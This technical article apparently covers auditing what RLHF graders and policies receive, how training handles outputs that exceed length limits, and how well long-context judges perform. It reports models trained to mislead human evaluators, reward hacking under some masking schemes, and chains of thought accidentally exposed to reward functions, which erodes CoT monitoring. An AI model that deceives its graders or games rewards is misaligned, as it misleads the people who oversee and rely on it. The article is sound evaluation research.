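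As a control, the team trained models on correctness itself. Correctness went up, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than before. Wen and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to exploit human weaknesses because the training score was flawed. They described their setup as standard practice, unlike earlier studies that deliberately induced misleading behaviour.

### Saving the exact input

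A grader's input is best saved after the last step that can change it. For a reward model or an LLM judge, that means saving the token sequence and converting it back to text. The template in the code and the training log are poor substitutes, because the template shows only which fields someone meant to include, and the log often holds the policy's whole output even when the grader received only part of it. For a human grader, the equivalent record is a screenshot and the time allowed, and for a program it is the tests it ran and the exact text it checked.

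Reading a few dozen saved inputs is enough. They should include some of the longest, since those are the most likely to be missing content.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report that in the reading task, the code sent both reward models the question, the two answers and the policy's response, but not the story. Checking one saved input would have been enough to reveal the omission.

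They found this after rerunning the experiment, which they had meant to build on. The trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, some A and others B. The published starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases, which the original team hadn't known. A policy that gives nearly the same answer to every question may be unable to tell the questions apart, so Chandna and colleagues checked the code for missing information.

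### Listing what the software cut

The list should have one row per field: task instructions, source documents, output, reasoning, tool results, reference answer and rubric. For each field, the auditor records its full length, the length that reached the grader, and whether the software cut, dropped or summarised the rest. A similar list for the policy's inputs is also useful. If the policy lacks the information to do the task, persuading the grader may be the only way to raise its score, and a developer who audits only the grader would not notice the missing information.

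In the reading task, the list looks like this:

| Who | Story (about 5,000 tokens) | Question and two answers | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | about the first 482 tokens | yes | writes it |
| Reward model | nothing | yes | yes |
| Human evaluators | all of it, for three minutes | yes | yes |

The policy received 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average story. Some of the cut was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but that is more than eight times what the policy received. The programming code shows how such a small limit can arise. It allowed 768 tokens for the prompt and output together and reserved 384 for the output, leaving 384 for the prompt. Anyone who raised the output allowance without raising the total would have shortened the prompt, probably without noticing.

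Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that Wen and colleagues' paper mentions none of this. An appendix table in that paper lists the task-specific reward model's input as the question, the answer options, and the policy's answer and argument, with no story. But the table also leaves the story out of the policy's input, and the policy did receive the beginning of it. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the reward model received no story or the table was just abbreviated.

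### Counting end markers

Reading saved inputs by eye shows what can go wrong, but not how often. To measure that, the auditor adds a short, unusual string to the end of every field, runs the material through the normal pipeline, and counts how many saved inputs still contain it.

Chandna and colleagues did this for the programming task. They added an "End" line to each problem description, shortened the text to 384 tokens as the code did, and checked whether the line was still there. It was missing in roughly 30% of cases. In their summary, they report about 35% for whole prompts, which also include tests. The policy was therefore trying to solve around a third of the problems without the full description. The same check on the reading task's reward models would have found the story's marker in none of the inputs.

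Counting takes little enough compute to do on every example. If an auditor has to sample instead, and all of 300 random inputs keep their markers, the true rate of loss is below 1% with 95% confidence. The auditor should break the count down by length and type of task, because a 2% loss overall can mean that the longest tenth of outputs loses its ending a fifth of the time. The count also goes out of date, because outputs often get longer during training, and a field that always fitted at the start may not fit a thousand steps later.

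An end marker survives when the software cuts text from the start or middle of a field, so long fields need markers at the start and at intervals as well. The markers add a few tokens, so a field that only just fitted without them will count as cut. Markers are also of little use for checking a summary, which can keep the marker and lose the content, or the reverse. For summaries, it's better to plant a specific fact, such as an invented failed test in an agent's log, and check whether the summary includes it. The auditor should run these checks on a copy of the data, since markers left in live training could affect the policy or the grader.

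Markers can also catch the opposite mistake, where a grader receives something it shouldn't. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of its Claude Mythos model's chains of thought to the reward function. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers may want to hide it from the grader, because a policy scored on its reasoning can learn to write reasoning that looks good but is less useful for monitoring. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. A marker placed in the reasoning field should have appeared in none of the grader's inputs. At a leak rate of 8%, a random sample of 50 inputs has a 98% chance of containing at least one leak.

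### Could a competent reader reach the right verdict?

Losing material doesn't always matter. A grader can check a sum without the story problem around it, and the last third of a log may be routine. So the final step is to give someone only what the grader received and see whether they can grade the work from that.

Chandna and colleagues ran a version of this check on the policy's side, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reader. They gave it the full story, the cut story, the question and the two answers. GPT-4o first had to pick the correct answer according to the full story, then decide whether the cut story was enough to determine the answer unambiguously. The first task checked GPT-4o's reliability as a reader, and it got 95% right on the training set and 92% on the validation set. It classified 86–88% of the cut stories as not containing enough information.

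That figure puts a rough ceiling on how well the policy could have done. If 13% of the questions are answerable and the policy guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is

0.13 × 100% + 0.87 × 50% = 56.5%

The policy started at about 52%, so it had only four or five points to gain by honest means. The real ceiling was probably a little higher, because an opening can hint at an answer without settling it. The control trained on correctness also suggests some room for improvement, if it used the same cut stories. GPT-4o had already seen the full story when it judged the cut one, which could have biased its judgment in either direction. A cleaner test would give a fresh reader only the cut version and compare the reader's accuracy with chance.

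The reward model was in a worse position because it had to judge answers from the argument alone, without the story. A competent reader in that position can notice a contradiction or a weak inference but can't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Such a reader may still beat chance if correct answers are easier to argue for, but that requires a policy that can identify the correct answer, and here its answers were mostly guesses. For most questions, then, the quality of the argument carried almost no information about whether the answer was right.

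The human evaluators don't do especially well on this test either. They had access to the story but not enough time to read it properly. Five thousand tokens is perhaps 3,700 words, and someone reading 240 words a minute gets through about a fifth of that in three minutes. Before any RLHF training, the evaluators were already wrong about 41–43% of the reading model's outputs, when they would have been wrong about 50% by guessing.

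### Restoring the story

An audit can show that information is missing, but measuring what difference it made takes another training run. Chandna and colleagues did one for the reading task with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Most of the stories didn't fit in Llama 2's context window, so they switched to Llama 3.1, which has a window of 128,000 tokens. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of after, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to describe a checker that marks each quotation by whether it appears word for word in the story.

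Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score rose with it. There was an early dip, when the policy sometimes hit its output limit before finishing its reasoning and answering, but it soon learned to finish in time.

This run changed several things at once, so they did another run with the new model and prompts but the original cuts. The policy again received only the opening of the story, and the reward model received none of it.

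| | Story cut for the policy and withheld from the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Score rose, accuracy went from about 52% to 50% | No run |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stayed near chance, without the original pattern | Score rose, accuracy went from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row is the fairest comparison because only access to the story differs. It shows that the missing story was enough to stop the policy from learning the task. But reintroducing the cuts did not reproduce what Chandna and colleagues call reward hacking, in which the score rises while accuracy falls. So the cuts alone can't explain the original result. The older model or the original prompts must also have contributed, and no run separated their effects.

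Chandna and colleagues nevertheless write that the hacking in their simulation was "entirely due to" the missing information, but their own runs don't support that. Supplying the information might have stopped the hacking in the original setup, but the table has no result for that case. It's also possible that the quotation checker stayed on when they reintroduced the cuts. If so, the reward model would still have received information about which quotations were genuine, and inventing them would have earned less reward than in the original setup.

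Whether the run with restored cuts counts as hacking also depends on their definition. The original fall in accuracy, 1.8 points, was small for a sample of 250 questions, and a policy that is already guessing can't do much worse than 50%. If we counted a rising score with no gain in accuracy as hacking, that run might qualify.

Neither team did the run that would be most useful for measuring the effect of a grader's limited view, in which the policy sees the full story and the reward model sees none of it. The policy could then work out the right answer, and the experiment would show whether it still learned to argue for wrong ones. The reruns changed what both models could see at the same time, so some or even most of the rise to 72% may have come from the policy being able to read the story.

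### A bug or part of the design?

Chandna and colleagues shared their findings with the original team, who replied that they had limited the information on purpose. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article against every argument. They said they had intended the reward to be flawed, but had not intended to deceive the human evaluators or rewarded the model for doing so. They added that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs even if the leading labs can.

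This is a fair defence, up to a point, of limiting what the reward model sees. Real graders often can't check sources, and it's useful to know what training does when they can't. But a person with three minutes can still check one suspicious quotation against the story, which a reward model without the story can't do. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the earlier work the team was following gave its judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. The defence is weaker for limiting what the policy sees, because graders' shortage of time is no reason to hide most of the story from the model that has to answer the question.

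So the experiment is poor evidence about standard RLHF in which the policy and the grader have the material they need, but better evidence about graders that can't check sources. The policy was trained against a reward model with no access to the story, and people who did have the story then accepted the policy's wrong answers far more often. This is close to the deceptive inflation described earlier, and it affected people as well as the reward model.

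Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so the rerun doesn't show whether that human result would hold with better inputs. They argue, plausibly but without testing it, that a policy has to fool its reward model before it can fool people, so preventing the first should prevent the second. They also didn't rerun the task-specific reward model, although it produced the largest increase in evaluators' errors. They expect it to have the same problem, since its input never included the story, even during training on human verdicts. They stopped there partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

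Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming task, where the case for a bug is less clear. The grader there ran real tests, so it wasn't missing a source document. But the policy could write at most 384 tokens, and a program cut off at that point would usually fail, so the limit worked much like a penalty for over-long outputs. They suggest this may have rewarded dense code, which people then found harder to check. If so, the limit could explain some of the tangled programs that Wen and colleagues attributed to training on a weak score. Raising the limit and repeating the human evaluation would help separate the two explanations.

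## Choosing the score for outputs that exceed the length limit

Every length limit needs a rule for scoring outputs that exceed it. If nobody writes one, the software applies a default, usually grading the truncated text or marking the output wrong. The choice matters most early in training, when 30–40% of outputs exceeded the limit in two of the projects described below.

A designer has four main options: score the cut text as it stands, give it a fixed penalty, leave it out of the update, or lower the score gradually as an output nears the limit. All four are available whether the policy reached its own length limit or finished a text too long for the grader. A later section covers agent runs that receive no score, which raise further problems.

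### Scoring the cut text as it stands

The score is then r(y₁…y_k), the reward for the fragment y₁…y_k, as in the earlier derivation. An LLM judge can still give the fragment some credit, but a reward model's score for it may be meaningless.

A typical reward model produces a number at every token of a text, but its training uses only the number at the end-of-text token, a marker that a language model writes when it has finished. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts and printed these numbers for one short summary. The numbers were between −7.1 and −4.4 over the opening words and 0.24 at the final question mark. The only real score was the 0.65 at the end-of-text token.

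If software cuts the text before the marker and still reads a score at the last token, that score is one of the untrained numbers. Huang and colleagues call the reward undefined in this case, but in a log it looks like any other score. These numbers were almost always negative in their models, so cut summaries would have looked bad whatever their quality, but the same may not be true of another reward model.

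This can also happen when the policy finishes its output but the reward model's own input limit cuts off the ending. The software therefore has to look for the marker in the text the reward model receives, not in the text the policy wrote.

### A fixed penalty

The simplest repair is to replace the undefined number with a constant:

R(y) = r(y) if the text contains the end-of-text token, and −1 otherwise.

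In Huang and colleagues' reproduction of the 2020 summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, the policy always writes 53 tokens, and the software discards everything after the first end-of-text token. A summary without an end-of-text token gets a score of −1. Huang and colleagues suspect that the original project also used this rule. Earlier OpenAI work had used it, and the original model's summaries always ended properly in fewer than 48 tokens.

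This rule gives every output a defined score. It also rewards brevity, because a policy that aims for a short summary is less likely to hit the limit. But once a summary is sure to end within the limit, the rule gives no further reward for shortening it. A reward model that favours long answers would also weaken the incentive to be brief.

An output that exceeds the limit has to score lower than a poor but finished one, and a score of −1 isn't always low enough. Huang and colleagues set their scale so that human-written summaries averaged zero, but one finished summary from their model before reinforcement learning scored −3.4. The model would have scored higher, at −1, by running past the limit. This penalty encourages finishing only when finished summaries usually score above −1. Their trained models did learn to finish every time, so the problem didn't last.

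They also warn about a bug that penalties aren't meant to fix. Many training scripts use the end-of-text token as padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length. The software ignores padding during the earlier training on example texts, so the model never learns to write the end-of-text token and often keeps writing until it hits the limit.

### Correct solutions that arrive too late

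A maths checker finds no final answer in an output that stops too early, so scoring the output as it stands amounts to a fixed score of zero. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, write the resulting reward as

R(y) = 1 if y is correct and |y| ≤ L, and 0 otherwise,

where |y| is the output's length and L the limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a sound solution that would have reached its answer at token 8,100 scores the same as a wrong one.

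He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, show that the average score is then p · m, where p is the share of outputs that finish and m is the share of finished outputs that are correct. Training can raise either factor. In their run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40% of outputs were too long at first. The score rose steadily over the first 100 steps, mainly because the policy finished more often, even though the accuracy of its finished answers fell sharply before slowly recovering.

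### Leaving outputs out, or penalizing them gradually

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, includes two alternatives that many later projects have tried. One is masking, which gives cut-off outputs an advantage of zero so that they don't contribute to the update. The reasoning is that the grader can't judge the quality of an unfinished solution, so training shouldn't act on it.

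The other is a penalty that starts before the limit and grows:

R_length(y) = 0 if |y| ≤ L − C
R_length(y) = (L − C − |y|) / C if L − C < |y| ≤ L
R_length(y) = −1 if |y| > L

*DAPO* sets L to 20,480 tokens and C, the width of the penalty zone, to 4,096, so the penalty begins at 16,384 tokens. It adds the penalty to a correctness score of +1 or −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A short wrong answer gets −1, and an answer cut off at the limit gets −2. A long correct answer still scores higher than a short wrong one, but the policy earns more reward by finishing before the penalty begins.

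With masking, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 30% to 36%. Another change brought it to 38%, and the gradual penalty then raised it to 41%. The team added each change on top of the previous ones, so the figures don't show what masking or the penalty would do alone.

### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one problem. Five finish, of which three are correct and two are wrong. The other three hit the limit, and two of those would have been correct if they had finished. Most of the projects in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes each answer's advantage from its group:

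A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If the three long answers are counted as wrong, the scores are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so a correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29. The table gives the advantages under each option. Those for the gradual penalty are based on DAPO's scores and the assumption that one of the three correct answers ends halfway through the penalty zone.

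| Treatment of the long answers | Finished, correct (three) | Finished, wrong (two) | Over the limit (three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, so all eight finish | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77, +0.77, −1.29 |
| Checked as they stand, score 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Fixed penalty of −1 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Masked before computing the mean | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Masked after computing the mean | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
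| Gradual penalty | +1.35, +1.35, +0.95 | −0.25 | −1.05 |

No option gives the two sound but unfinished solutions the +0.77 they deserve, because the grader can't distinguish them from the third cut-off answer. If the score is zero, training makes all three less likely. Many recipes make this worse by giving every token in a batch equal weight, because the cut-off answers are the longest. If the finished answers average 4,000 tokens and the limit is 8,000, the three cut-off answers supply 24,000 of the group's 44,000 tokens. More than half of the text in the update is then penalized for being cut off, although most of that penalized text comes from sound solutions.

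With the fixed penalty of −1, the finished wrong answers in this group score exactly the average, so training does nothing to discourage them. A penalty much larger than the difference between right and wrong teaches the policy mostly to finish. But writing the scores as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 makes no difference, because the formula removes any change of scale.

### What masking does to unfinished outputs

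The two versions of masking are easy to confuse in code, but they affect the policy differently. When a cut output scores zero, the update follows the gradient of p · m, which is p∇m + m∇p. The second term is the pressure to finish. The same algebra for masking, leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, gives

- masked before computing the mean: p∇m
- masked after computing the mean: p∇m + m(1 − p)∇p

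In the example, p is 5/8 and m is 3/5. The pressure to finish is 0.6 if unfinished outputs score zero, 0.225 if they are masked after the mean is computed, and zero if they are masked before. With masking before the mean, a finished wrong answer gets −1.22 and an unfinished one gets 0, so the policy can raise m by letting its doubtful attempts run past the limit.

He et al. observed this pattern when they tried both versions. When they masked before computing the mean, finished answers became more accurate, but the share of cut answers kept rising and overall accuracy in training fell. They describe this as a form of reward hacking. Masking after the mean gave results between those of masking before it and not masking at all, as expected from the algebra. DAPO describes masking the loss of cut outputs, which suggests that it first computed the mean over all outputs, including the cut ones.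 That would have preserved some pressure to finish.

*EasyPPO* (2026) found the same problem in PPO, an older algorithm that uses a critic, a second model that predicts the score, instead of the group average. When cut outputs were left out of both the policy's and the critic's training, almost every output eventually ran over the limit. A critic trained only on finished outputs learns to predict m when it should predict p · m. Leaving cut outputs out of only the policy's training was the most stable of the three options tested, and it scored higher than keeping them in both.

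Masking can also remove too much data. In a run from *What Broke & Why*, many good solutions regularly hit the cap. Masking them discarded most of the batch and often left too few answers per problem to compare. The reward went flat, and nothing in the loss showed why, but raising the cap fixed the problem.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on coding models, masks only a set proportion of eligible cut-off outputs. An output is eligible if it doesn't have a wrong answer and isn't repeating itself, which the paper tests by checking whether the last 128 tokens match the 128 before them. The paper reports that masking 30% of eligible outputs made lengths grow about as fast as masking all of them. Partial masking also led to higher final performance than full masking or none, and it avoided the rapid decline that followed full masking.

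### Why the advice differs

Four widely cited projects reached different conclusions about how to score outputs that exceed the length limit. *DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) kept the score at zero and changed other parts of the algorithm. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* changed its scoring rule as the limit grew.

| Project | Starting model | Limit (tokens) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | General 32B model, not yet trained to reason at length | 20,480 | Mask, or penalize gradually |
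| He and colleagues | 7B model that already reasons at length | 8,000 in the masking tests | Score zero |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 | 7B model that already reasons at length | 8,000, rising to 32,000 | Mask at short limits, penalize at 32,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5B and 7B models that already reason at length | 4,000 | Score zero, with a different normalisation and choice of problems |

Part of the difference comes from the starting models. DAPO's model was still learning to reason step by step, and its answers grew longer as it improved, so penalizing length could suppress that skill. The model that He and colleagues trained already wrote very long answers. After the training stage with an 8,000-token limit, its average answer on AIME 2024, tested with a 32,000-token limit, fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with similar accuracy, so much of the original text was evidently unnecessary.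 Length and accuracy both rose again in later stages with higher limits. Their masked and unmasked models were equally accurate at 32,000 tokens, so masking had only made the answers longer.

The best choice also depends on the share of outputs over the limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, about 30% of outputs exceeded the 8,000-token limit at the start, and masking clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 tokens and not at all at 24,000. At 32,000, the penalty worked better. The team tested both final models with 64,000 tokens to see whether the penalty had only taught the model to fit the 32,000-token limit. The penalized model still led on all four benchmarks, by 0.3 to 3 points.

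AceReason-Nemotron still disagrees with He and colleagues about the 8,000-token stage, and neither project fully explains why. One possible reason is that AceReason-Nemotron used fairly easy problems at that stage, most of which a stronger model solved in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Answers cut off at the limit are probably more often sound but wordy when the problems are easy, so scoring them zero would introduce more errors. The two teams may also have masked cut-off answers differently.

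Later papers have had mixed results with DAPO's methods. *JustRL* (2025) added the gradual penalty to a simple recipe for a 1.5B model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. In *VL Norm* (2025), masking gave the longest answers on the Countdown number puzzle and the gradual penalty gave the shortest, but neither improved performance.

Before training, a developer can measure how often outputs cut off at the limit would have been correct by having the starting model continue a few hundred of them to several times the limit and then running the checker on the results. If most turn out correct, as in the eight-answer example, a score of zero is usually mistaken, and a higher limit or masking makes more sense. A penalty does little harm if few are correct, because a zero is then usually accurate.

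### Very short limits

Liu and colleagues wanted shorter answers, so they set a limit of 4,000 tokens for models whose answers averaged 7,700 or more. They argue that earlier attempts lost accuracy because of the optimiser, not because the penalty was too crude. Before any training, the variation in advantages within each group rose from 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. They call this a variance, but scores of 0 or 1 can't have a variance above about 0.27 in a group of 16. They may have measured a standard deviation or a rescaled score instead, though the trend is clear in either case.

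The tight limit also left nearly half of the problems with no successful answer among 16 attempts, so those groups provided no training signal. *TRiMS* (2026) reports a similar share, over 50%, early in its training with a length limit. A tighter limit makes the model fail some attempts at problems it would otherwise always solve, so scores in those groups vary more. It also makes the model fail every attempt at some problems it would otherwise solve only sometimes.

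GRPO handles such groups badly because it divides by each group's own standard deviation. A single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. Under a tight limit, that single success may be a lucky short attempt. Liu and colleagues instead subtract the group's mean and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With this change, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps, while under GRPO it kept falling.

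They also let each update change the probabilities of unlikely tokens by more, and replaced problems on which all attempts scored the same. Without those replacements, easy problems came to dominate the batch, and answers settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. With the full recipe, the 7B model's average length fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose at least slightly on all five benchmarks.

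Other projects adjust the limit to the problem. A variant from Liu and colleagues allows 2,000 tokens for problems the model usually solves and 4,000 for the rest. This cut the 7B model's average length by another 10%, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 53.9%. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) shortens only unusually long answers to problems the policy already solves reliably. It then grades the shortened text again, so an answer loses its reward if the shortening removes its conclusion.

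Another approach is to give credit for whatever the policy finished. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* puts several problems in one prompt and scores an output by the share it answers correctly before the cutoff. If one output solves two of three problems and another solves one, training can still compare them even though both were cut off. The paper recommends logging the share of groups whose scores differ, since neither the average reward nor the share of cut-off outputs shows how much the policy can learn from a batch.

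### Shorter answers or skipped work?

When a policy's answers get shorter, it may have stopped repeating itself or stopped doing something useful, such as checking its result. The training score can rise in either case, so a developer needs other measurements to tell the two apart.

The most direct way to test whether training removed only redundant text is to compare the models from before and after training at a limit far above the training limit, as Liu and colleagues did with 32,000 tokens. If the trained model writes less but performs as well as the original, the text it dropped was probably redundant. A test at the training limit would favour the trained model even if it had lost some ability, because the original would still run out of tokens.

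If many answers hit the length limit during testing, a comparison between training methods may not support any conclusion. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) handles this by calculating the worst case for GRPO, which it compares with a method that trains only on a model's own correct answers. The GRPO models exceeded the 4,352-token cap more often. The paper counted all their cut-off answers as wrong and all the other method's cut-off answers as correct, and GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. The paper draws no conclusion about less familiar problems, where 20–55% of GRPO's answers hit the cap.

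Averages can also hide losses on hard problems. Zhao and colleagues cut a 1.5B model's average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, and its overall accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.0% to 23.3%. Pass@N, the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of N attempts, also fell on that test, from 40.0% to 36.7%. Pass@N is a better guide to whether the model has lost an ability or just become less consistent. The drop in Pass@N is one problem in 30, so it could easily be chance, but a developer should check for this kind of loss on a larger set of hard problems.

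After Liu and colleagues' training, the average number of reasoning steps on AIME 2024 fell from 245 to 108 for correct answers and from 736 to 131 for wrong ones. These counts alone don't show whether the model stopped going in circles on problems it couldn't solve or began to give up sooner. Its stable accuracy with a 32,000-token limit makes the first explanation more likely.

These measurements don't detect skipped work that leaves the final answer unchanged, and they don't apply to reports or advice with no single correct answer. For those, a reader can list the points a good output needs, such as the main finding, the evidence for it and its known exceptions, and count how many the shorter version keeps. A report that states the exceptions in one sentence instead of three is more concise, while one that omits them has skipped work.

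## Measuring whether a grader uses long text that fits its window

A grader may miss much of an output that fits its window, even though the software cuts nothing and the grader returns an ordinary score. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that LLM judges of code were more accurate when the whole prompt fitted their window, but most of the judges still did not match the best model on those examples.

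A grader's effective capacity is the length of the longest input it can judge accurately, and it is often far below the size of the context window. Developers usually have to measure it themselves, because a model's specifications list only the window's size.

### How to measure effective capacity

The test starts with pairs of short outputs that differ in one important respect, such as whether a figure is right. The developer adds the same surrounding text to both outputs, which makes them longer but keeps the difference in quality fixed. The grader then judges each pair at 1,000 tokens, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, up to its window. If the developer tolerates a loss of 5 points compared with short text, the effective capacity is the longest length before the loss exceeds that limit.

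A second test keeps the length fixed and moves the difference from the start of the text to the end. A grader can be accurate on average and still miss most errors in the middle, and a policy can exploit a weakness that is always in the same place.

The pairs have to be the same at every length, or a change in difficulty will look like an effect of length. With 150 pairs and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 8 points, so finding a small drop takes several hundred pairs. The short versions also matter as a baseline. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that most of the open-weight and specialist reward models it tested did only slightly better than chance when judging answers against supplied context, a problem that shortening the text won't fix.

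The text around the error may also matter. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) describes a design that varies the surrounding text and the error's position together.

An LLM judge that compares two outputs should see each pair in both orders. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, did this with pairs of creative texts, and GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of them. Kimi-K2.6, a newer model, did so on 10.6%.

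For a reward model, the gap between the two scores is worth recording as well as which is higher. Under the usual σ rule, a gap of 0.2 points corresponds to only a 55% predicted chance that a person prefers the better output. A reward model could rank every pair correctly at 30,000 tokens while hardly penalizing the error, and a plot of accuracy alone wouldn't show how small the penalty was.

The developer also has to rule out truncation. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares judges with windows of 512 to 4,096 tokens. It reports the share of items that lost any text and the share of tokens that each type of judge received. Without such figures, a low score on long inputs could mean that the grader never received the text.

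### Long source documents

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether graders can judge answers about long documents. They took questions, documents and reference answers from existing datasets and had various language models answer the questions. They scored the answers with an automatic metric and counted the higher-scoring one as better. For summaries, the metric was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference's wording an answer shares in the same order.

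The benchmark has 1,000 pairs, plus 900 items in which the grader ranks two to four answers. In half of the pairs, the same model wrote both answers but was given a damaged input for the worse one, such as one with part of the document missing.

In a first study, Tang and colleagues tested four language models as judges on questions about a single document and on synthetic reasoning problems. They used 150 pairs in each of seven length bands, from under 1,000 tokens up to 128,000. Most judges did well in the shortest band, and one got nearly 100% on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing, and none was consistently above it at greater lengths. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as models with 70 billion, so size alone didn't help.

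### Why some scores were far below chance

A judge guessing at random would pick the better answer about half the time, so poor understanding alone can't explain a score of 0%. Tang and colleagues found that on long inputs, judges often ignored the required format or wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts. They attribute the scores below chance to malformed output, which counts as wrong.

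A judge's reported score is the share of its verdicts that software can read multiplied by the accuracy of those verdicts. A score of 30% could mean that the judge usually prefers the worse answer, or that half of its verdicts are unreadable and 60% of the rest are right. In *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a judge called Skywork-Critic picked the best of four answers 25.1% of the time, no better than guessing, but 68.8% of its verdicts were invalid. If both figures cover the same questions, about 80% of its valid verdicts were right.

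Malformed verdicts still matter in training because, if they become more common as outputs get longer and the software scores them as zero, training will favour short outputs. There is a similar problem in agent runs with the score rate, which is the share of outputs that fit the grader's window and get a score.

Tang and colleagues also tested a wider set of judges on pairs from all the tasks. The table shows the accuracy of some of them, rounded to the nearest per cent. Con-J is a 7-billion-parameter judge that the team later retrained.

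| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 44 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 60 | 45 | 33 | 46 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61 | 57 | 60 | 64 | 70 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 49 | 58 | 57 | 65 | 81 |
| Con-J, original | 65 | 55 | 27 | 17 | 19 | 1 |
| Con-J, retrained | 65 | 55 | 55 | 48 | 53 | 74 |

Gemma's zeros are the easiest to explain, because its window is only about 8,000 tokens. Llama scored 75% at 4,000 tokens, so the collapse at that length in the first study doesn't happen on every kind of task.

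Gemini and Qwen2.5 were most accurate on the longest inputs, probably because the tasks change with length. Questions about a single document make up 45% of the benchmark's items at 128,000 tokens but only 4% at 4,000. Safety items, on which Gemini scored just 37.9%, make up 24% at 4,000 tokens and don't appear above 16,000. So these figures can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the task.

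The strongest evidence against a general collapse comes from a classifier, a reward model that returns a number instead of writing a verdict and so can't produce malformed text. The classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, scored between 59% and 83% on the seven kinds of pairs without any long-context training from the team. But it ordered only 41% of the two-answer rankings correctly, even though ranking two answers is the same task as choosing between them. With 300 such items, that is too far below 50% to be chance. The automatic labels or the scoring of the rankings may be wrong.

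### Stretching the window and retraining

Tang and colleagues first tried two common methods to extend the window of a grader called Con-J from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. One method, YaRN, rescales how the model represents the positions of tokens. The other fine-tunes the model on long examples. Both improved Con-J's judgments of long inputs somewhat but made it significantly worse on RewardBench, a standard test with short inputs. At 128,000 tokens, both versions also had a strong length bias.

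Their own recipe for training a grader has two stages. First, they find the passages of a document that matter for the verdict and have a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone. Then they put the rest of the document back around the passages and train the grader to give the same verdict from the long version. This way, the labels don't depend on a judge's reading of 128,000 tokens.

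The second stage deals with explanations that contradict their verdicts. Several models score each answer separately, and the team keeps the judgments that agree most and least, then trains the grader to prefer the ones that agree most. The two stages take at most 36 hours in total on eight A100 processors.

Con-J's average accuracy across the six lengths rose from 30.7% to 58.4%, and its RewardBench score barely changed (84.4% to 84.3%). Qwen3-8B rose from 38.4% to 62.1% but lost 3.4 points on RewardBench. Much of the gain must come from producing valid verdicts, since guessing in the right format could have raised Con-J's accuracy from about 1% to 50% at the longest length. Two classifiers, which had no format to learn, gained only 2 to 3 points on the full benchmark from a version of the recipe.

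The full benchmark's averages are also hard to compare with chance. The paper puts random guessing at 37.5%, but its appendix defines a ranking metric that gives credit for each answer in the right position. Guessing would then average about 43%, close to the best retrained judge's 43.9%.

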